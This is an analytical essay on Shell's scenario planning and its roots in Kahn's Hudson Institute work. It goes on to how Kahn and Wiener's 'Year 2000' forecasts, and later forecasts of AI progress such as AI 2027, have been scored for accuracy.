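1. The planners worked out what each oil-producing country would want. Saudi Arabia could not usefully spend the income from the 20 million barrels a day that the companies hoped for by 1985, so it had reason to leave oil in the ground. Iran's reserves would start to fall after about five years, and it would then prefer higher prices to higher output.
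2. They concluded that a disruption of supply was predetermined. They dated it to 1975, when the companies were due to renegotiate their price agreement with the producers, and wrote three scenarios about how the world might respond.
3. They wrote three more in which supply somehow stayed sufficient, to show managers how much they would have to believe. The "three-miracles" scenario needed large oil finds in every region at once, producers willing to exhaust their reserves for their customers, and no war or accident, since there would be no spare capacity.
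4. When too few managers changed their plans, the team made the disruption itself the surprise-free scenario for 1973. It added two "phantom" scenarios in which the crisis came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early.

For the first miracle, Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30 per cent chance of a large enough find. If the regions are independent, the chance of success in even three of them is 0.3³, or less than 3 per cent.

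Wack kept Kahn's idea of several consistent futures. At first he also kept the surprise-free scenario, for much the same reason as Kahn and Wiener. He thought it rarely comes true, but that managers will reject a set of scenarios if they cannot recognise their own outlook in it. By 1973 he had reversed the scenario's content by putting a major upset at its centre.

Wack does not apply the term "first-generation" to Kahn, but it fits the canonical variations fairly well, because it is hard to see what decisions they would change. The comparison is a little unfair, since Kahn and Wiener were writing about the whole world for a scholarly commission, while Wack was studying one commodity for managers who had to decide whether to build refineries.

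The usual account of Shell's success is somewhat overstated. According to Shell (2013), the company's decision makers were ready for the Arab oil embargo of October 1973 because they had already imagined it. But Wack reports that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them. Jefferson (2022) goes back to the planning documents in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*. A Shell paper of January 1971 put oil at no more than $2.75 a barrel by 1975, and even the "Energy Crisis" scenario of January 1973 went no higher than $6.15.

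Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, writes that he had privately guessed $10 to $12 and that the price rose about as far as he expected. His memory is weaker evidence than the documents, which show that the planners foresaw the direction of the change but badly underestimated its size. Madureira similarly credits Wack, Newland and James Akins with guessing what was coming and calls their predictions almost successful. Jefferson adds that the early scenarios helped persuade Shell to buy half of a nuclear reactor business in 1973, a costly investment that it had left by 1981.

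Fosbrook explains why the simpler version spread. Shell insiders published two articles on the scenarios in 1979 and 1980, and neither mentions Wack. His fame owes much to the business journalist Art Kleiner, who wrote about him in 1989 and later ghost-wrote books by two of Wack's colleagues, Peter Schwartz and Arie de Geus. Several accounts that look independent therefore passed through the same writer.

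Shell also used scenarios outside its own planning. Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a study of the company's scenario archives, argues that Shell used them to answer both the oil producers and the Club of Rome, who were each describing oil as a limited resource. Wack partly confirms this, saying that his team presented its scenarios to the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. Shell's planners adopted Kahn's method, and Andersson finds that they were also strongly influenced by his argument against limits, which held that a complex system corrects itself and settles into a new balance.

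### Hudson or the book

Shell began its own studies of the year 2000 around 1967, but the shared date is weak evidence that they descended from Kahn and Wiener's book. Wack says Shell undertook them because oil projects take so long to build that a six-year plan was too short. The year 2000 was also an obvious round number, and Bell's Commission and Mankind 2000 had both chosen it before the book came out.

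Some of the evidence for the book's influence on corporate planning conflicts with the dates. Fosbrook describes *Some Thoughts on the Year 2000*, a paper that the scientist James Lovelock wrote for Shell, as a response to Kahn and Wiener's book, but he dates the paper to 1966, a year before the book was published. A connection is more plausible for a Shell survey of energy from 1985 to 2000, finished in December 1967, but Fosbrook says Bell's Commission inspired it.

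The link to Hudson itself is much stronger. According to *Ghost in a Shell*, Wack and Newland took part in a 1967 exercise under Kahn at Hudson to test whether growth could continue forever. Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* gives the same date and nearly the same description, so it may not be an independent source. Jefferson dates Newland's close involvement from 1968. He agrees that Kahn and Hudson "spurred on" Shell's interest, but adds that Hudson had little to offer on energy.

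Shell's scenario names also suggest Hudson's influence. *Ghost in a Shell* reports that Hudson's work for companies produced two main futures, a harmonious "standard" world and a "world of internal contradictions", and that Shell renamed the standard world the "Belle Epoque" in its first scenario exercise. Jefferson dates both of Shell's scenarios to a planning book of October 1974, and Fosbrook, following the 1979 article by Shell's planners, also gives 1974. That date is therefore more likely than the date of the first exercise. The two worlds do not match the nine in *The Year 2000*, but Shell still seems to have taken them from Hudson's corporate work.

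The method also predates the book. It appeared in Hudson's 1963 report for the Pentagon, and Fosbrook writes that Shell's exploration division was trying out Hudson scenarios on political risks by 1966. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) reports that people usually attribute the roots of Shell's method to Kahn and Wiener. This is right about Kahn, but the book's role is doubtful. Wack's article credits Kahn's "scenario approach" and never mentions *The Year 2000*.

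The book itself probably contributed by attracting customers. Fosbrook reports that Shell's executives assigned Newland to work on the long-term future after learning that their rival Exxon was using Hudson's conclusions from *The Year 2000*. He dates this to about 1967, so Exxon may have been working from seminars and drafts before the book went on sale.

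## How the forecasts were scored, and what AI forecasters took from them

A scenario that a company uses only to test its plans cannot really turn out right or wrong. The hundred technologies that Kahn and Wiener called "very likely" by 2000 can, and several people have counted how many arrived. The best-known count is by Richard Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*

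### The hundred technologies

According to Muehlhauser, Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each forecast independently on a five-point scale. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, and a 2 ("Okay") meant a good prediction that had come true. A 3 meant "Not Yet", a 4 meant "Oops", and a 5 meant "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" About 45 of the 100 forecasts had a mean rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

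The rule is stricter than it looks. Because the scale mixes whether a prediction came true with how impressive it was, one dissenting judge could make a dull but correct prediction fail. If seven judges rate an item "Okay" and the eighth says "Not Yet", the mean is 17/8, or 2.125, and the item fails. If one of the seven had said "Bingo" instead, it would have passed.

The four best-rated items were:

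- inexpensive, high-capacity communication, both local and worldwide
- pervasive business use of computers
- direct satellite broadcasts to homes
- multiple uses for lasers and masers, the microwave equivalent of lasers

The four worst were:

- human hibernation for months or years
- human hibernation for hours or days
- nuclear explosives for mining, excavation and power
- cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence

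The judges agreed most on plainly worded items, such as the satellite broadcasts, and least on vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

An abstract of *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* lists the nine fields into which Albright sorted the items. About 80 per cent were correct in computers and communication, compared with 50 per cent or less in each of the other eight fields, which include aerospace, defence, health, materials and transport. Albright explains the gap by trends already visible in 1967, when the components of computers and communication systems were getting steadily better and cheaper. Better components made more complex uses possible, while lower costs let more people experiment, and their work kept the trend going. He advises forecasters to look for such trends.

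This probably explains part of the gap, but the advice is easier to apply afterwards than in advance. Aircraft had also been getting faster for decades by 1967, and then airliners stopped getting faster. A forecaster who followed the advice would still have had to know which trend would last, which is close to Nisbet's complaint about trends in general. The wording of the items may also explain some of the gap. A forecast of "pervasive business use of computers" is much easier to meet than one of months of human hibernation, whatever the trends in either field.

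Andy Hines, who runs a graduate programme in foresight at the University of Houston, regraded the same hundred items because Albright's result seemed low to him, but his count came out close to Albright's. He set out to grade strictly and found that 49 had clearly occurred by the turn of the century and another 25 were close. Accepting the near misses would have raised his total to 74, so the score depends heavily on how strictly a judge reads the wording.

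Forecasters who grade their own work tend to report higher rates. Hines reports that he and his colleagues scored about 67 per cent on their own forecasts, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78 per cent for his.

### Confidence and the cost of being wrong

The hit rate of 45 per cent was far below the confidence that Kahn and Wiener expressed, though it might be respectable for difficult predictions. Muehlhauser argues that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true, since they gave even the "less likely" items on their second list odds that work out at 17 to 83 per cent. He concludes that they were "hugely overconfident". For comparison, he cites a review of studies in which untrained people answered general knowledge questions and were right 70 to 80 per cent of the time when they said they were 90 per cent sure.

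The Brier score puts a number on this kind of error. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability a forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The following figures are only an illustration, because Kahn and Wiener never gave a probability for each item. Suppose they had put every item at 90 per cent:

- The 45 items that came true would cost (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 each.
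- The 55 that did not would cost (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 each.
- The average is 0.45.

Someone who knew nothing and said 50 per cent every time would score 0.25. Even if Kahn and Wiener meant only 65 per cent by "a great likelihood", their score would be about 0.29, which is still worse. But in computers and communication, about 80 per cent of the items came true, so confidence of 90 per cent would have scored 0.17. Their confidence was nearly justified in that field, but they were wrong to extend it to the other eight.

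Muehlhauser gives several caveats. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same hundred items, so it is hard to know how obvious each one seemed at the time. Many items are too ambiguous to score well, and Kahn and Wiener denied that they were predicting anything in particular. Muehlhauser concludes that they did expect nearly all of the list to come true, though he finds this hard to imagine because the list was so radical. The missing comparison with other experts is the most serious problem for judging their skill. It does less to excuse their confidence, because forecasters can always give a lower probability when they find a question hard.

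### Output and population

The economic projections are easier to compare with official figures, as long as both are in the same year's dollars. TIME's *Can The Millennium Deliver?* (1998) looked back at the reports of the 1960s and found that they had forecast a GNP of $3.6 trillion, about $5 trillion below the actual figure. The $3.6 trillion fits Kahn and Wiener's best estimate, near the top of their range, but they worked in 1965 dollars, so the gap doesn't by itself show that they were too cautious.

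According to the official national accounts, American output after inflation slightly more than tripled between 1965 and 2000, from about $692 billion to about $2,200 billion in 1965 dollars. The 2000 figure was within Kahn and Wiener's range of roughly $1,500 billion to $4,000 billion, but their best estimate of $3,600 billion was about 65 per cent too high. That estimate implied growth of nearly 5 per cent a year, whereas the economy grew by about 3.3 per cent. Output per head more than doubled, to about $7,800 in 1965 dollars, but this was only about half the top of their per-head range.

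Kahn and Wiener did better on population. Their low and high figures for total output and output per head imply an American population of about 265 to 300 million, and the 2000 census counted 281 million. Their surprise-free figure for the world was 6.4 billion, against an actual total of about 6.1 billion. They rejected a simple continuation of 1960s growth, which would have given 7.2 billion, so their corrections to the trend made the forecast more accurate.

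The same contrast appears in a much larger sample. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Muehlhauser wrote his evaluation, wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts when deciding what to fund. It commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which checked predictions from sixteen documents, including *The Year 2000*. Of the 435 forecasts Mullins could verify, those about population succeeded 41 per cent of the time and those about the economy only 18 per cent. Forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time, and those based on expert opinion 16 per cent. Olaf Helmer had boasted of a general theory of prediction, but the RAND study he wrote with Theodore Gordon was right on only 11 of 61 forecasts.

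Kahn and Wiener got 12 out of 32 forecasts right, or 37.5 per cent, which put them eighth among the sixteen documents. The score is hard to interpret because Mullins allowed longer forecasts a larger error. To count as a success, an event had to happen within 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A ten-year forecast could miss by three years and still count, while a forecast made in 1967 for 2000 could miss by almost ten.

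Mullins estimates that a random guess would succeed 21 per cent of the time, averaged over forecasts of every length and assuming that events could fall anywhere within a 59-year span. At the distance of *The Year 2000*, the window is about twenty years, a third of that span, so a random guess would be right about a third of the time. If most of the book's 32 forecasts were for 2000, their success rate of 37.5 per cent is barely better than chance. The window widens with the length of the forecast, which may also be why Mullins found long forecasts no less accurate than shorter ones.

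Two more of Mullins's findings need care:

- **Every method beats guessing.** The statistical test asked only whether a method did clearly worse than guessing. Expert opinion passed with a success rate below that of a random guess.
- **Forecasters are as likely to be too early as too late.** Mullins could measure the error in years only for events that eventually happened. Human hibernation never arrived, so a calculation of this kind leaves it out, although it is the plainest sort of excess optimism.

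Scoring a list of forecasts also doesn't account for developments that nobody predicted. Bell conceded to TIME that the reports of the 1960s had missed the dramatic change in the role of women.

### "True" artificial intelligence

The book's forecast of machine intelligence is a single entry on the second list, "'True' artificial intelligence". Kahn and Wiener gave it the same wide odds as the rest of that list and did not define "true".

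The forecast for 2000 failed on any ordinary reading. A computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but by 2000 machines still lacked the rest of human intellect. The chess win would once have seemed decisive. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes a history of the field that says young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed great chess playing held the core of human intellect. Even so, Kahn and Wiener were more cautious than some people in the field. The same page cites a claim that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

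Their caution also makes the miss hard to score. Its Brier score would be only 0.03 at a probability of 17 per cent, but 0.69 at 83 per cent. One miss is too little evidence to judge whether a range that wide was reasonable.

As of late 2026, whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as "true artificial intelligence", which it did not define. AI systems now do expert work in mathematics, programming and research, and they speed up the development of their own successors. Most readers in 1967 would probably have called that true artificial intelligence, in which case the forecast came true about a quarter of a century late. A stricter standard would require a machine at least as good as top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, although some forecasters see a substantial chance of it arriving before 2028.

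### A hit rate of about half

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, used the book's record to defend long-range forecasts about AI. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. The economist Tyler Cowen had responded to arguments like this by asking how well earlier thinkers had predicted the future. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky accepts that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, but he distinguishes overconfidence from an inability to make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true. He writes that people often get 40 to 50 per cent of such predictions right, and then look foolish because they were so sure.

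His own evidence comes from three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because their fame did not depend on being right. A research firm, Arb, searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and scored those about events at least thirty years ahead. Among the unambiguous cases, Asimov was right 44 per cent of the time, Clarke 47 per cent and Heinlein 32 per cent.

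Arb also graded each prediction's difficulty by how far it departed from what people already believed, which provides a partial version of the comparison that Muehlhauser found missing for Kahn and Wiener. On the difficult predictions, Clarke's success rate rose to 58 per cent and Heinlein's fell to 1 in 17. The grades are hindsight guesses about what seemed obvious decades earlier, but they separate the writers far better than the raw totals do.

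Karnofsky is right that overconfidence and lack of skill are different faults. A forecaster who says 90 per cent and is right half the time can learn to say 50 per cent. But this does not show that Kahn and Wiener had much skill. A skilled forecaster should also know which predictions are more likely to come true, and Kahn and Wiener were as confident in their predictions about hibernation as in those about computers.

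The raw hit rate is also a weak measure because forecasters choose what to predict. State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the next twelve months, graded 69 of its own predictions and counted 48 per cent as full hits. Kahn and Wiener had a similar hit rate for forecasts that looked about thirty times as far ahead. The similarity probably depends more on what people find interesting enough to predict than on how far ahead they can see.

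Karnofsky argues that even a 50 per cent hit rate on hard questions is enough to take forecasts of transformative AI seriously. That follows if the stakes are as high as he thinks and these forecasts are about as accurate as Asimov's, rather than as poor as Heinlein's. He expects them to be better than either, because the people making them have spent thousands of hours on the arguments and trained themselves to state probabilities. This is plausible, but it cannot be tested with the sample of science fiction writers.

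Kurzweil is a closer comparison, since he relied on trends in computing, the sort Albright recommends. Karnofsky reports that Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were about evenly split between true and false, but for 2019 false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. Kurzweil expected changes too soon, even though hardware trends continued.

The software engineer Dan Luu examined futurists' records in detail and reached the opposite conclusion. According to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argues that the overall record is quite bad and counts against current attempts to influence the distant future.

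### Forecasts of AI itself

Muehlhauser, Mullins and Karnofsky all use *The Year 2000* directly, and all three worked for or under contract to Open Philanthropy. The gradings of recent AI forecasts are only a parallel, because they score other people's predictions, over months or a few years, and do not build on Kahn and Wiener's results. They are useful here because the forecasters usually gave numbers and dates, so readers can tell whether the forecasts were too fast or too slow.

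The earliest of these forecasts underestimated the pace of AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, predicted too little progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. By the second year the machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

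A larger tournament in 2022 had a similar result. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, and 38 of their questions had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters, despite their good general record, underestimated it most.

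Forecasts for 2025 were more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of whom already expected very capable AI soon.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Very small |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | Very small |
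| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | about 0.6% | Too fast |

The revenue error is the most striking. Even people who expected rapid progress underestimated revenue. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that a correct figure and the fastest growth many respondents assumed would still have produced only $19.2 billion.

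*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the scenario closest in form to Kahn and Wiener's work. It describes, period by period, how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent. Unlike Kahn and Wiener, Kokotajlo and colleagues state that their goal is predictive accuracy. The year in the title was their single most likely date for human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

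They use the scenario much as Kahn and Wiener told sceptics to use the Standard World, as a norm from which to measure differences. They compare events with the story, estimate how fast reality is moving relative to it, and adjust their forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress on numerical measures at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In the scenario, the top score on SWE-Bench Verified reached 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue, though, was slightly higher than predicted.

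The forecasters again scored their own predictions, but an outside assessment produced broadly similar results. In spring 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker* counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, and found that some risks were appearing before the capabilities expected to cause them.

The forecast timelines behind the scenario grew longer during 2025 but soon shortened again. In April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI programming agents had improved faster than they expected. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. One of the measures furthest behind was how much AI was speeding up AI research.

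Three months later that measure was ahead of *AI 2027*. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that the speed-up from AI was 1.7 times, five months ahead of the scenario. For most of its first eighteen months the scenario had forecast progress that was too fast, but it was now too slow on the measure its authors cared about most. Their own model had done worse, since in August even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.
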